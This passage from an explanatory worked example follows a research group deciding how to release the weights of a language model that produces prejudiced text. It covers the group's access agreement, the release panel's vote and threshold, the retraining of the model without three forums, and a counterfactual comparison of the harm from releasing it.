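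So that others can check the prejudice rates, the group publishes all 6,000 continuations, with personal details removed, and every reader's verdict. Checking the slang score requires the weights and the test code. Checking the claim about the three forums also requires the training text, which is full of personal details. The group therefore publishes its training code and the number of posts from each forum, and lets approved researchers use the text on a university computer. These researchers could retrain the model there without the three forums for a few hundred dollars, since one run takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

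The group offers the weights to anyone who describes a non-commercial study, whether or not they have a university post. Its agreement forbids users from sharing the weights, except with a journal's reviewers. The group cannot veto papers, and users are liable only for their own breaches.

A panel of five decides by majority vote: two of the researchers, a university librarian and two people from communities that the model often demeans. They vote four to one to withhold the weights from the general public. The dissenter argues that anyone could collect the same forum posts and train a copy. The others answer that people who spread prejudice by accident would not go to that trouble. The librarian has 21 days to answer each application, and the panel hears appeals.

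The group publishes its statement on 1 March and sets a review for 1 September. The panel will release the weights if the model's rate, without any filter, is less than one percentage point above the other model's, even at the top of the 95% range for the difference. If the panel misses the date, the library will announce this on the model's web page, but it will not release the weights automatically, because a release cannot be undone.

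By September the librarian has granted seven of eight applications. The researchers have removed the three forums and retrained the model, which now scores 70% on slang. On 3,000 new prompts, 39 of its continuations (1.3%) are prejudiced, and the other model's rate is again 1.0%. The difference is 0.3 points (range −0.2 to 0.8), so the new model meets the condition. By the same guesses, releasing it would still add about 860 prejudiced outputs a year. The panel accepts this for the sake of the better performance on slang. The group publishes the new weights with a model card. It keeps the original weights available to approved researchers because the figures in the paper describe that model.

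Suppose that in March the other model had written 150 prejudiced continuations instead of 30, a rate of 5.0%. Releasing the forum model would then prevent 4,000 prejudiced outputs a year by replacing 200,000 of the other model's outputs, and add 600 through 20,000 new outputs. The net reduction would be about 3,400 a year, or between 1,300 and 5,500 after allowing for sampling error. The panel should then publish the forum model in March, even though it would be exactly as prejudiced as before, and state its 3.0% rate in the model card. The researchers should still remove the three forums from the training data and release the better version when it is ready, because they know how to fix the fault and have the resources to do so.
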